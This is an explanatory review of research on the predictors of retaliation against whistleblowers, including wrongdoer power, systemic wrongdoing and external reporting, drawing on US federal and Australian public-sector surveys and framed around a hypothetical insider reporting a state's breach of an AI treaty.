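# What predicts retaliation against whistleblowers, and what it implies for insiders who report a state's breach of an AI treaty

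## What counts as retaliation, and why power should matter

A whistleblower is a current or former member of an organization who reports its wrongdoing. Whistleblowers include accountants, nurses, soldiers, teachers and civil servants. Some keep their jobs and a few are promoted, but others lose their work, and a small number face prosecution or violence. Since the early 1980s researchers, most of them in the United States, have tried to identify which features of a case are associated with worse outcomes.

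Their findings also bear on a case that nobody has been able to study. Suppose states agreed to limit certain kinds of AI development and one of them secretly broke the agreement. An engineer inside the program might want to tell the treaty body, the international organization that would receive reports and check compliance. She would be reporting a state-directed breach, meaning a violation of an international obligation that the state's own authorities ordered or knowingly protect. No such agreement is in force, so any forecast about her has to extrapolate from people in other situations.

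### Who counts, and what counts

*Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) gives the standard definition of a whistleblower. A whistleblower is a present or former member of an organization who lacks the authority to stop wrongdoing under its control alone, and who discloses it to someone who may be able to stop it. People whose job is to find problems still qualify, and the job doesn't always protect them. One of the paper's examples is a Defense Department auditor who said his employer transferred him against his will after he reported price-fixing by a supplier of aircraft parts.

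An internal report goes to someone inside the organization, such as a supervisor, an ethics office or a hotline. An external report goes to someone outside it, such as a regulator, a legislature, the press or an international body. Some scholars reserve the word "whistleblowing" for external reports. Near and Miceli included both kinds, partly because researchers have to study them together to find out whether they lead to different treatment.

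Retaliation, or reprisal, is harm done to a person because he or she reported wrongdoing. OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, defines it as adverse action that an employer takes against an employee for this reason. According to the legal guide FindLaw, most retaliation claims under American discrimination law consist of a protected act (such as filing a complaint), an adverse action and a causal link between them. The everyday meaning is wider than the legal one and includes harm done by colleagues and strangers.

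The mildest reprisals exclude the reporter, as when managers stop inviting her to meetings or move her office. *A Word to the Wise*, by Miceli, Near and Dworkin, cites a US Supreme Court ruling under which acts this small can make an employer liable. Marks on the record, such as an undeserved bad appraisal, are more serious, followed by material losses such as a pay cut or a transfer to an undesirable location; the University of New Mexico lists all of these in its guidance to staff. Demotion and dismissal are more serious again. *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), adds harm from the public, who may call the reporter a spy or a squealer. A state, unlike a company, can also charge her with a crime, such as disclosing official secrets. The most serious reprisals are physical. *What Happens After Whistleblowing?*, a review of 34 studies by Edirisinghe,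 Vleugels and colleagues (2025), mentions a whistleblower who was physically intimidated on an American campus, and other cases in which a whistleblower's partner lost a job.

### Three claims, and two meanings of "worse"

Three claims about who fares worst are worth testing:

- Retaliation is harsher when the wrongdoer is powerful. Power here means the wrongdoer's rank and the degree to which the organization depends on him or her.
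- Retaliation is harsher when the wrong is systemic (repeated, widespread or part of how the organization works) or sanctioned (the leaders ordered it, approved it or knowingly tolerate it).
- Retaliation is harsher when the report is external.

"Harsher" retaliation can mean retaliation that is more likely or more severe, and people often confuse the two. If one employer gives half of its whistleblowers a bad appraisal and does nothing worse, while another has one in twenty arrested and leaves the rest alone, retaliation is ten times as likely at the first but far more severe at the second. A predictor is any feature of the person, the wrong or the report that is associated with more or less retaliation, whether or not it causes it. It could raise the likelihood of retaliation without changing the severity, or the reverse. A small chance of prison may matter more to someone deciding whether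 to report than a large chance of a bad appraisal.

### The theory: who depends on whom

The main theory in this field treats a report as an attempt at influence, a phrase used in *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers* (Rehg, Miceli and colleagues, 2008). A member of the organization tries to persuade other members to stop the wrongdoing. Sometimes this works, sometimes it fails, and sometimes the other members retaliate.

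In Near and Miceli's model, whistleblowing involves four decisions. The observer decides whether the activity is wrong, and then whether to report it. The organization's leaders decide whether to halt the activity and whether to punish the person who reported it. These last two decisions are separate. Leaders can halt the activity and still fire the person who reported it, or they can continue it and ignore her.

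Dependence drives the leaders' choices. Near and Miceli borrow the sociologist Richard Emerson's idea that power is the reverse of dependence, so if you need me more than I need you, I have power over you. Leaders are more likely to halt an activity when they have another way of getting what it provides, and when they expect to lose a lot by doing nothing. They are more likely to punish the whistleblower when they don't much need her, when they think the charge is frivolous, and when they have no substitute for the activity she wants stopped.

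Near and Miceli put all this in words, but rough arithmetic makes the logic easier to see. Say a sales director wins contracts worth $5 million a year by paying bribes, and an accountant reports him to the chief executive. Replacing the accountant would cost $200,000. If the firm keeps the bribes and pushes her out, the chief executive sees a one-in-twenty chance of exposure, which would cost $20 million, so the expected loss is $1 million. Stopping costs $5 million, and carrying on without the accountant costs $1.2 million. A chief executive who cares only about money resists and gets rid of her. (All the figures are invented.)

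Retaliation should be more likely when the wrongdoer is powerful. Near and Miceli wrote mostly about an organization's dependence on the wrongdoing, but the same reasoning applies to its dependence on the wrongdoer. If the wrongdoer had been a junior clerk fiddling his expenses instead of the sales director, the firm would have lost nothing by stopping him and might have thanked the accountant. A senior wrongdoer also often controls the reporter's appraisals and assignments, and can punish her without anyone else's approval.

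Similarly, an organization has more to lose by stopping when the wrongdoing is systemic. Near and Miceli give the example of a multinational company that can open sales offices in some country only by bribing local officials. Because the company has no legal alternative, they expect it to resist change, and they propose that organizations retaliate more when they depend heavily on the wrongdoing. If leaders approved the wrongdoing, the people who judge the complaint are also the people it accuses. They may believe that what they did was legitimate, in which case they will regard the complaint as frivolous and punishing the reporter as fair.

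The claim about external reports is harder to derive. An external report threatens managers more than an internal one because it brings in regulators, lawsuits and newspapers and publicly defies their authority. But once the report is out, firing the whistleblower doesn't withdraw it. Leaders who punish her at that stage must want to cut off her access to further evidence, discredit what she has already said, or frighten the next person. Formal models cover this last motive, retaliation as a deliberate threat, in detail.

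Retaliation can also cause external reporting, which complicates the evidence for this claim. Near and Miceli cite earlier case studies in which most corporate whistleblowers complained internally first and went outside only after they were rebuffed and punished. Rehg and colleagues likewise found that women who had suffered retaliation were more inclined to use external channels the next time. A survey that records only whether people went outside and whether they suffered retaliation would therefore find the two together even if going outside added no danger. Near and Miceli also expect few external reports to concern trivial matters, so external reporters would tend to have more serious cases to begin with.

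None of this applies unless the leaders know whom to punish, so identifiability, meaning how easily they can work out who made the report, comes first. The accountant is fairly safe if she sends an anonymous tip from a department of five hundred, but leaving her name off won't help her much if only four people ever saw the ledger.

### The same theory predicts restraint

The firm can also depend on the whistleblower. If the accountant is the only person who understands the firm's books, losing her might cost $6 million instead of $200,000, and the chief executive would do better to stop the bribes and keep her. Near and Miceli therefore predict less retaliation against a whistleblower who is hard to replace, and more in large organizations, which can reassign anyone's duties.

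An outside ally should also restrain reprisal. Suppose a regulator takes up the accountant's complaint and the chance of exposure rises from one in twenty to one in two. Carrying on would then have an expected cost of $10.2 million, compared with $5 million for stopping. An external report can therefore make reprisal more likely by increasing the threat to the leaders, or less likely by bringing in an ally who can deter them. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on how much the ally can do.

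The evidence is mixed on whether power protects whistleblowers. Rehg and colleagues surveyed military and civilian employees of a large US base and found that men with little power reported more retaliation, consistent with the theory, but they found no such link among women. Miceli told the finance magazine CFO that even women with significant power in the organization had no protection. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* supports the theory, describing research by David Mayer and others in which speaking up counted in favor of people in leadership positions.

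An older study, *Correlates of Whistle-Blowers' Perceptions of Organizational Retaliation* (Parmerlee, Near and Jensen, 1982), suggests otherwise. It surveyed people who had filed complaints of job discrimination and found that organizations were more likely to retaliate against whistleblowers they valued for their age, experience or education. Edirisinghe and colleagues suggest that the finding on age may be because older employees know more and can expose worse things. Other valued employees may pose the same risk.

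The theory is weak here because it can explain either outcome for a valued employee. If she escapes punishment, the explanation is that the organization depends on her, and if she is punished, it is that she posed a threat. A study can only test the theory by measuring dependence and threat separately, and a questionnaire item on seniority or education doesn't do that.

Outside allies also have a mixed record. Edirisinghe and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which support from government agencies and non-governmental organizations did little to reduce bullying by the whistleblower's colleagues. This fits the reasoning that retaliation depends on its consequences for the retaliator, because a regulator can fine the firm but can't penalize colleagues who stop talking to her at lunch.

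Some retaliators may not be calculating. *Why good guys finish last* (Sumanth, Mayer and Kay, 2011) notes that researchers had so far explained retaliation mainly through power and resource dependence, and it examines emotion and people's need to justify themselves. A manager who feels betrayed might well dismiss somebody the firm needs.

### How researchers measure it

Researchers mostly measure retaliation by asking the whistleblower. Of the 34 studies that Edirisinghe and colleagues reviewed, 31 took only the whistleblower's perspective. Some questionnaires list as many as 24 acts, from harassment to demotion, and the respondent ticks those that happened. Others consist of a single yes-or-no item, which measures the likelihood of retaliation. Researchers often treat the number of acts ticked as a measure of severity, but it is an imperfect one because someone who ticks five minor slights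 scores higher than someone who ticks only "dismissed".

Published rates of retaliation vary widely, probably in good part because studies ask different questions of different people. CFA Institute's *Retaliation against Whistle-Blowers* (2012) summarizes a 2011 survey of US workers in which 22% of those who reported wrongdoing said they had experienced retaliation. Edirisinghe and colleagues cite a study by Rothschild and Miethe in which 69% of the whistleblowers lost their jobs or had to retire. In their later review, *Whistle-Blowing* (1996), Near and Miceli treated it as an open question whether most whistleblowers suffer retaliation.

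Asking reporters whether they suffered retaliation introduces several errors. A reporter sees the act but has to guess the motive. INFORMS, which published the 2008 study, describes retaliation in its release "as perceived" by the women surveyed. A reporter who expects trouble may mistake an ordinary reorganization for revenge. She may also miss a real reprisal, such as a promotion that a manager quietly gave to someone else. Memory adds more error, since the studies ask about periods ranging from six months to five years, and a person who later lost her job may see earlier events differently. Surveys of current staff also miss the most severe cases because they can't reach anyone the employer has already dismissed.

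Employers usually say that the reporter was bad at the job. Miceli and colleagues say they have too often heard managers dismiss a whistleblower as just a troublemaker, but they accept that some complaints come from chronic low performers seeking to distract attention. The University of New Mexico's guidance counts a transfer or a reprimand as retaliation only if there is no legitimate business reason for it, which is what the two sides dispute. Personnel files don't settle the dispute, because a bad appraisal is itself one of the most common forms of reprisal. The best check would be to compare appraisals from before and after the report, but that requires following people over time, and 30 of the 34 studies collected data at only one point.

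### Reading a correlation

Researchers in this field usually report results as correlation coefficients, and Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran alone pooled 193 of them. A correlation coefficient, written *r*, is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two things follow a straight-line relationship. Zero means there is no such relationship. At 1, the data fall exactly on a rising line, and at −1, on a falling one.

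Take 200 imaginary whistleblowers, half of whom reported a powerful wrongdoer.

| | Suffered retaliation | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful wrongdoer | 40 | 60 |
| Minor wrongdoer | 20 | 80 |

For a table like this, *r* is (40 × 80 − 60 × 20) divided by the square root of (100 × 100 × 60 × 140), or about 0.22. So a coefficient that looks small can mean that the risk doubles, from 20% to 40%. It still predicts individual outcomes poorly, since 60 of the 100 people who reported a powerful wrongdoer suffered no retaliation. The correlation also doesn't establish that the wrongdoer's power caused the retaliation. Powerful people may commit bigger wrongs, and bigger wrongs may provoke more retaliation whoever commits them.

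Self-reports can also inflate the correlation, because the same aggrieved person usually describes both the wrongdoer and the retaliation. If ten of the 60 unharmed people in the top row mistook a routine reassignment for retaliation, the row would read 50 and 50, and *r* would rise from 0.22 to 0.31 even though there had been no more actual retaliation.

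## Surveys of American government employees, and the pooled results

Most tests of the theory use surveys of American government employees. The largest surveys come from the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, a federal agency that also judges appeals from people who say their managers punished them for disclosing wrongdoing. The board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) compares two of these surveys, from 1992 and 2010.

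Both surveys went to random samples of the workforce. Researchers who start from known whistleblowers mostly find people whose cases went badly enough to reach a court, a journalist or a campaign group. A random sample also includes people who had no trouble after reporting, such as a clerk who told her supervisor about some missing laptops and heard nothing more about it.

### How often federal whistleblowers suffer reprisals

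In 2010 about 42,000 people replied, or 58% of those the Board asked. They worked in 24 departments and agencies, including Defense, Energy and State but not the CIA. The Board asked whether, in the past 12 months, they had personally observed or obtained direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity involving their agency, and 11.1% said they had, down from 17.7% in 1992. About 65% of them told somebody, though some told only a friend or colleague. Among those who made a report, 42.5% said that others had identified them as its source.

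The Board focused on this last group when it measured reprisals. In 2010, 36.2% of the group said management had retaliated or threatened to, compared with 36.9% in 1992.

So the rate of about one in three applies only to whistleblowers whose identity came out. If the others suffered nothing, the rate for everyone who made a report was 42.5% of 36.2%, or about 15%. The same calculation for 1992 gives about 20%. Reporting therefore seems to have become somewhat safer between the two surveys, but only because fewer reporters became known. Those who did become known fared no better than before. (Some of the others may have suffered too, since a manager can punish someone he merely suspects.)

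The Board also sent questions to the inspectors general of 32 agencies, who investigate wrongdoing within their agencies, and 24 replied. One wrote that anonymity makes retaliation "nearly impossible". Another complained that wrongdoers often use circumstantial evidence to work out who the source was. A third suggested that an anonymous whistleblower give the office a list of people who know the facts and include her own name. If something in the final report then pointed to her, she would look like a witness who had to cooperate. But one office advised against anonymity when only a handful of people knew the facts. It recommended that the employee let the office release her name, because retaliation is easier to prove if managers definitely knew she was the source.

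The wording of the question also affects the results. When the Board gave identified whistleblowers a list of things that might have happened to them, 21.6% ticked an actual reprisal and 13.3% a threat. So at most 34.9% ticked one or both, slightly less than the 36.2% who answered yes to the single question. On the same list, 44% ticked that nothing had happened to them, and 7.1% that management had given them credit.

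### More severe, or just easier to recognize?

The likelihood of reprisal hardly changed between 1992 and 2010, but the severity may have. The Board asked people who had experienced a reprisal or a threat what form it took. These are some of the reprisals that managers or colleagues actually carried out:

| Form of reprisal | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Shunning by colleagues or managers | 48.8% | 63.5% |
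| Verbal harassment or intimidation | 47.6% | 54.3% |
| Poor performance appraisal | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| Less desirable or less important duties | 36.1% | 45.9% |
| Denial of promotion | 18.5% | 38.9% |
| Demotion | 3.1% | 14.8% |
| Suspension | 2.5% | 14.7% |
| Dismissal | 0.7% | 8.9% |

Shunning, harassment and poor appraisals were the most common forms of retaliation in both years. The most serious forms increased the most in proportion, although the overall rate stayed steady.

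The increase is uncertain, though, because only about 400 people answered this question in 2010. The 8.9% who reported a dismissal were about 36 people, and the margin of error is five percentage points either way. The Board also found the dismissal figure odd because it had surveyed only current employees. A dismissed employee could appear in the survey only if she had got her job back or found another government job.

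Employees may also have become more likely to call something a reprisal. In 1992, 79% of respondents said that their agency had never informed them of their rights if they suffered retaliation for whistleblowing. In 2010, 55% agreed that their agency had educated them about their rights. An employee who has had this training may recognize a denied award as a possible reprisal, when she would previously have blamed bad luck.

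Multiplying 8.9% by 36.2% suggests that about 3% of identified whistleblowers lost their jobs, compared with the 69% who lost their jobs or had to retire in Rothschild and Miethe's sample of known whistleblowers. The true federal rate is presumably higher, since most dismissed employees were no longer there to answer the survey, but there is no way to tell how much higher. It may still be lower than the rate in many private firms because, as Edirisinghe and colleagues note, the law protects federal employees from dismissal for reporting misconduct, while many other American employers can dismiss people at will.

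In an earlier comparison of three survey periods, Miceli, Rehg, Near and Ryan (1999) found a different trend. Perceived retaliation rose, while much the same predictors worked in each period. Because the predictors changed little, there is some reason to think they might carry over to other settings, but the rise in retaliation is a reason not to assume that the rate of one in three would.

### Support from supervisors and colleagues

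Researchers find most consistently that the attitude of the people around the whistleblower predicts retaliation. Edirisinghe and colleagues summarize two of the early studies, both by Near and Miceli. *Retaliation against Whistle-Blowers* (1986), a study of federal employees, found more retaliation where supervisors and top managers were hostile. Three years later, they reanalyzed the Board's surveys of 1980 and 1983, which covered 15 and 22 federal departments, and found the same pattern, except that hostile colleagues predicted retaliation too. In both studies, whistleblowers suffered more kinds of retaliation when the wrongdoing was more serious.

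Personal characteristics seem to matter less. Edirisinghe and colleagues report that tests of pay, tenure and working hours have often found no effect larger than chance could easily produce. In 2010 the Board saw no sign that gender, salary or age influenced what happened to identified whistleblowers, although it warned that the group was too small for reliable distinctions. It also found no substantive difference between Defense Department employees and everyone else.

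Support probably matters because supervisors can personally carry out many of the reprisals in the table. A supportive supervisor can refuse to do so, and can tell a more senior manager that the whistleblower is good at her job.

But support overlaps with the outcome it is supposed to predict. Almost two thirds of the people who described reprisals in 2010 said that colleagues or managers had shunned them. A whistleblower whose colleagues shun her will presumably also say that they don't support her. If a researcher counts shunning as retaliation and lack of support as a predictor, the two will correlate partly because they measure the same thing.

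The order of events is also uncertain. Suppose a whistleblower's colleagues back her in March, see her lose her bonus in June and start avoiding her in July because they fear for their own bonuses. A questionnaire in September will record an unsupported whistleblower who suffered retaliation, and the lack of support will look like a cause of the retaliation when it was a consequence. A researcher could reduce both problems by asking how much support whistleblowers had before they reported and by leaving shunning out of the count of reprisals.

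The finding about top managers is relevant to the claim about sanctioned wrongdoing, because leaders who approved a wrong would be expected to resent a report of it. But leaders who had no part in the wrong can also resent a report, for example because they think it's false or because it embarrasses them. Hostility from leaders is therefore weak evidence that they approved the wrong.

The finding about seriousness also shows little about systemic wrongdoing, since a single theft can be serious and a wasteful routine can continue for years without doing much harm. In the 2010 survey, 44.4% of those who had seen wrongdoing said that it happened frequently. When the Board asked for the most serious case they had seen, 38.9% chose waste from a badly managed program, 4.6% a danger to public health or safety, and 0.2% bribes or kickbacks. Much of this wrongdoing is systemic but fairly mild, and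 few people would go to great lengths to hide it. A more direct test would compare reprisals for reporting frequent wrongdoing with reprisals for reporting isolated acts, but the Board discusses retaliation against all identified whistleblowers together.

### The wrongdoer's power

Rehg and colleagues' study of the large US base tested the theory's ideas about power more directly. According to CFO, the sample was 3,288 employees of a mostly civilian military unit in the Midwest. Women made up 37% of the sample, and 37% of all the employees sampled had reported some kind of wrongdoing in the past year.

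That second figure is about five times the federal rate in 2010, when roughly 7% of employees had both seen wrongdoing and told somebody. The difference may come from the questions, since the Board asked about illegal or wasteful activity, while the wrongs in the base study included mismanagement and sexual harassment, as Edirisinghe and colleagues note. Retaliation rates may not have differed much. The same review cites a 2004 study by Near and others, also at a US military base, in which 37% of identified whistleblowers suffered retaliation.

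Rehg and colleagues analyzed their data with structural equation modeling. Researchers using this method draw a diagram with arrows from supposed causes to supposed effects. They then estimate the strength of all the arrows together, so that each estimate accounts for the other causes of the same effect.

Women perceived more retaliation than men. Among men, lack of support from others and low power predicted retaliation. Among women, the predictors were lack of support, the seriousness of the wrongdoing, and whether it affected the whistleblower directly. The last result makes sense if many of these women were reporting harassment. A woman who reports that her supervisor harassed her can't hide that she is the source, and she may have to keep working for him.

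Rehg and colleagues measured the wrongdoer's power, but it isn't among the significant predictors for either sex. Edirisinghe and colleagues, however, report that whistleblowers suffered more kinds of retaliation when the wrongdoer was more powerful. These results are compatible, because a predictor can correlate with retaliation on its own but lose significance when researchers add other predictors.

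This can happen either because the predictor never mattered (powerful people might just commit more serious wrongs, for example) or because it works through one of the other predictors. Suppose that 80% of people who report a powerful wrongdoer lose the support of those around them, compared with 40% of those who report someone with little power. Suppose also that, whoever the wrongdoer is, 50% of unsupported whistleblowers suffer retaliation and 10% of supported ones do. The overall risk is then 42% for those who report someone powerful and 26% for the rest. A model that includes support will show no direct effect of the wrongdoer's power, even though that power raised the risk by more than half.

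The second explanation seems at least as plausible as the first. People have an obvious reason to keep their distance from someone who has just accused the commander's deputy. If a wrongdoer's power works by reducing support for the whistleblower, the base study is compatible with the claim that powerful wrongdoers are more dangerous to report. To test this, researchers would have to estimate how strongly the wrongdoer's power affects support, and how strongly power and support each affect retaliation.

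The differences between men and women are harder to interpret. Edirisinghe and colleagues say the study found that the links between retaliation and several predictors, including seriousness, tended to be stronger for men. But in the model Rehg and colleagues report, serious wrongdoing was a significant predictor for women and not for men. The women's results also probably come from fewer whistleblowers, about 450 compared with about 770 men if both reported wrongdoing at the same rate. Later experiments by Kundro and Rothbard, which Whistleblowers Blog describes, suggest that women in powerful positions face more retaliation than men of similar rank.

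Surveys of whistleblowers may also understate the danger of accusing a powerful wrongdoer because of who decides to report. Miceli and Near (1985), in *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, surveyed nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organizations. They found that people who had observed wrongdoing were more likely to report it if it was serious and they had convincing evidence. An employee might well want stronger evidence before accusing her director than before accusing a junior clerk. If so, a survey of whistleblowers would compare well-documented accusations against directors with weaker ones against clerks. The stronger evidence would protect some of the people who accused directors, so a director's power would look less dangerous than it was.

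American law has at times made this problem worse. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that an employee who tells a wrongdoer about his own misconduct has not made a "disclosure", because the wrongdoer already knows about it. The Board's report explains that the Whistleblower Protection Act therefore didn't cover such an employee. In the Board's survey, a third of those who saw wrongdoing told their immediate supervisor, more than told any other official recipient. An employee who did so could lose her legal protection if the supervisor was the wrongdoer.

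### Did the reprisal come before or after the external report?

The federal surveys contain few external reports. In 2010 about 4,700 respondents had seen wrongdoing. Of these, 1.8% (about 85 people) told a member of Congress or congressional staff, 1.1% (about 50) told the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency that handles whistleblowers' complaints, and 0.6% (about 30) told the news media. These counts are rough because the Board weighted its results to represent the whole workforce. Fewer still would have been identified and then suffered a reprisal, so comparing, say, people who told the media with people who told the Special Counsel would depend on a handful of cases.

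Even a larger sample would leave the problem that retaliation can drive people to report externally. Imagine that 1,000 employees report wrongdoing to their managers and that 300 of them suffer retaliation. Of these 300, 90 are angry or desperate enough to go to a regulator. Only 35 of the other 700 do the same. Suppose, too, that nobody suffers any further retaliation after going outside. A survey at the end of the year would find this:

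| | Suffered retaliation | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Also reported externally | 90 | 35 |
| Reported only internally | 210 | 665 |

In the survey, 72% of those who reported externally suffered retaliation, compared with 24% of those who reported only internally. Every reprisal happened before anyone reported externally, so external reporting added no danger, even though it appears to triple the risk and its correlation with retaliation is about 0.35.

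Among women at the US base, retaliation was linked to a readiness to go outside, which suggests that retaliation does sometimes come first. Rehg and colleagues found no such link among men, although both men and women who suffered retaliation had worse relationships with their supervisors. Miceli and colleagues say that threats alone fail to discourage many whistleblowers and encourage some to go to the media or other outsiders. Their example is Jeffrey Wigand, the tobacco industry whistleblower.

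The study of the base can't fully settle the matter, however, because its answers came from a single survey. The researchers' diagram shows retaliation leading to external reporting, but the two would also be correlated if external reports had provoked the retaliation. The question was about blowing the whistle *again*, which makes the researchers' interpretation more likely because it at least separates a later decision from the original report.

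The Board's surveys give more direct evidence, because the Board asked people what they did in response to a reprisal or a threat. In 2010, 37.6% had complained to a higher level of management in their own agency, 9.2% had filed a complaint with the Office of Special Counsel, and 4.0% had filed an action with the Board itself. Between 1992 and 2010, the share who went to the Special Counsel rose from 1.9% to 9.2%, and the share who did nothing fell from 45.2% to 26.4%. These complaints were about the reprisal, but it's hard to complain about a reprisal without describing the report that led to it. Outside investigators therefore sometimes learn of an internal report because managers punished the person who made it, even though the managers wanted to keep investigators out.

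None of this shows that external reporting is safe, because a whistleblower may suffer one reprisal before she reports externally and a worse one in response. Researchers could separate the two by asking for the date of each report and reprisal, and counting only the reprisals that came after the external report. Following people over several years would be better still, but studies that reviewers classify as longitudinal don't necessarily do that. Edirisinghe and colleagues include the reanalysis of the 1980 and 1983 federal surveys in this category, but the two surveys covered different numbers of departments and apparently different samples of employees. Researchers can use such data to tell whether retaliation became more common, but not what happened to a particular employee after she reported externally.

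### What pooling adds

Any single survey can mislead by chance or because of something peculiar to one workplace. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran therefore carried out a meta-analysis, in which analysts collect every available correlation between the same two things, such as supervisor support and retaliation, and average them, giving larger samples more weight. If surveys of 100, 900 and 1,000 people find correlations of 0.40, 0.10 and 0.20, the plain average is 0.23 but the weighted average is about 0.17, because the highest figure comes from the smallest survey.

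The analyst can also check whether the results differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, the relationship probably varies between settings, and the average may not describe any of them well. For example, a correlation that is strong in the army and absent in hospitals might average out to a weak one.

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples, with 18,781 people in total. These totals overstate the evidence on retaliation, because they also include correlations for whether people said they would report wrongdoing and whether they actually did. For each outcome, the correlations covered many predictors, so the average for any one predictor of retaliation can have used only some of the samples.

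Edirisinghe and colleagues also found a small literature, with only 18 journal studies of what happens after whistleblowing published between 1982 and 2014, even though that period ends nine years after the meta-analysis. They searched a limited set of databases and journals, so they will have missed some. Near and Miceli wrote several of the 18, and more than one used the Board's data. Two papers that analyze the same survey aren't two independent tests, even if both find that support matters.

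Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran concluded that retaliation "might best be predicted using contextual variables", as distinct from characteristics of the whistleblower or of the wrongdoing. This fits the federal surveys, in which hostile managers predicted retaliation and pay and tenure generally didn't. It seems to count against the claim about systemic wrongdoing, since how widespread a wrong is would be a characteristic of the wrongdoing. But here too one predictor may work through another. If a wrong involves half the department, few colleagues will want to support the whistleblower, and in a pooled table that effect would show up under context.

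They also found that personal, contextual and wrongdoing characteristics were all more strongly related to people's intentions to blow the whistle than to actual whistleblowing. People answering a hypothetical question don't risk their income or have to face a real supervisor. The same gap could affect experiments that ask people how they would treat an imaginary whistleblower, so a strong effect there may be weaker in a real office.

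The meta-analysis dates from 2005, so it doesn't include the study of the base or the 2010 survey. The 2025 review by Edirisinghe and colleagues covers more recent work, but it describes the results without averaging them. A new meta-analysis would reduce the error from small samples, but if self-reports inflate the correlation in most of the studies, the average would be inflated too.

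## Surveys of Australian, Norwegian and company employees

Australian researchers asked how the wrongdoer's rank affects the danger and what happens after an external report, two subjects on which the American federal surveys provide little information. Brown (2008), in *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector*, presents the results of a survey he led across the federal government and three states. According to Queensland's Crime and Corruption Commission (2007), the survey went to 23,000 public servants in 118 agencies, and 7,663 of them, about a third, replied.

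### One in five

The survey asked about the most serious wrongdoing people had seen in the previous two years. The researchers excluded anyone who had complained only of a personal grievance, such as bullying or an unfair selection process, and anyone who had reported as part of their job, such as a manager reporting a subordinate. The remaining whistleblowers, about 900 people, separately rated how well or badly managers and colleagues had treated them because of the report.

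Of these whistleblowers, 22% said that managers, colleagues or both had treated them badly. Another 46% noticed no change in how either group treated them, and the remaining third said that at least one group had treated them well and neither had treated them badly.

Managers did most of the harm, with about 13% of whistleblowers complaining of managers alone, 4% of colleagues alone and 5% of both. This surprised people in the agencies, where managers and the staff who handle complaints had rated colleagues as the bigger problem.

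The survey reached only current employees, so Brown and his co-author Rodney Smith estimated how much counting former employees could raise the rate of mistreatment. In Queensland, 6.4% of public servants left during the two years. Smith and Brown assumed that 24% of the leavers were whistleblowers, twice the normal share, and that all of them had been mistreated. For every 1,000 current staff, there would then be about 120 current whistleblowers, 26 of them mistreated, plus 15 mistreated leavers. The rate would rise to 41 in 135, or about 30%. They thought these assumptions too pessimistic, so they took 30% as an upper limit on the likelihood of mistreatment, though not on its severity.

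The share of reporters who said managers had treated them badly varied widely between agencies, from under 5% to more than 46% among the 55 agencies with at least ten reporters.

### Rank, seriousness and spread

Brown and Jane Olsen used the same survey to look for predictors of bad treatment. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of bad treatment while holding the others constant. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose managers mistreat 10% of people who report someone of their own rank or below, so the odds are 10 to 90. If the odds ratio for reporting a superior is 2.7, the odds for people who do so are 27 to 90, a risk of about 23%.

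These are the odds ratios Brown and Olsen found. A dash means the factor added nothing significant once the others were in the model.

| Factor | Bad treatment by managers | Bad treatment by colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The matter went outside the agency | 4.7 | – |
| Nothing improved after the report | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| The wrongdoing was directed at the reporter | 3.5 | – |
| A wrongdoer ranked above the reporter | 2.7 | – |
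| More than one person was involved | – | 2.8 |
| The reporter's work group had fewer than 20 people | – | 2.1 |
| Seriousness (each step on a five-point scale) | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Frequency (each step on a five-point scale) | 1.5 | – |

The result for rank supports the claim about powerful wrongdoers more directly than anything in the American federal surveys. It also fits the theory that rank matters to managers but not to colleagues. Managers act for the agency, which depends on its senior people, so managers have more reason than colleagues to care how senior the accused is.

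Two of the factors measure how systemic the wrongdoing was. Colleagues treated whistleblowers worse when several wrongdoers were involved, presumably because each wrongdoer had friends in the team. Managers treated them worse when the wrongdoing was frequent. The ratio for frequency, 1.5, is smaller than the others, but it applies to each step on the scale. Four steps separate "just this once" from "all the time", so the odds at the top of the scale would be nearly five times those at the bottom. This estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 1.4 and 17 times.

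The seriousness of the reported wrongdoing had a stronger effect on colleagues than on managers. The researchers had thought the effect might run the other way, with colleagues resenting reports of minor wrongdoing more than reports of serious wrongdoing.

People whose reports led to no improvement had about four times the odds of bad treatment by managers, but whether the agency investigated at all was not among the predictors. Some of these people may have been disappointed and described their disappointment as mistreatment. Brown and Olsen think this explains only a limited number of cases, and that a finding in the whistleblower's favor protects her because it's hard to punish someone who has just been proved right. A third possibility is that leaders who need the wrongdoing to continue have a reason both to leave it alone and to punish the person who reported it, so the two outcomes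 would occur together even if neither caused the other.

Confidentiality was not a significant predictor once the other factors were taken into account, even though 83% of whistleblowers who escaped bad treatment said that nobody or only a few people knew they had made the report, compared with 63% of those who suffered it. Brown and Olsen point out that the few people who know usually include those with the strongest motive to retaliate.

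The researchers used a computer to choose the factors from about 18 candidates by statistical significance, and they acknowledge that another selection method might have produced a different list.

### When the risks combine

Brown and Olsen then compared two extreme groups. In the higher-risk group, the matter had gone outside the agency and nothing had improved. In the lower-risk group, the matter had stayed inside and things had improved. Managers treated 71 of the 104 people in the higher-risk group badly (68%), compared with 20 of the 410 in the lower-risk group (5%). Both groups include people with personal grievances, because the groups would otherwise have been too small.

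Their figures also show how much the wrongdoer's rank mattered within each group:

| | Wrongdoer ranked above the reporter | Wrongdoer at the same level or below |
|---|---|---|
| Went outside, nothing improved | 61 of 81 treated badly (75%) | 10 of 23 (43%) |
| Stayed inside, things improved | 15 of 149 (10%) | 5 of 253 (2%) |

Reporting a superior was more dangerous than reporting an equal in both rows, whether or not the case went well. But the risk differed far more between rows than between columns. Someone who reported a superior and got results internally was much safer than someone who reported an equal, got no results and then went outside the organization.

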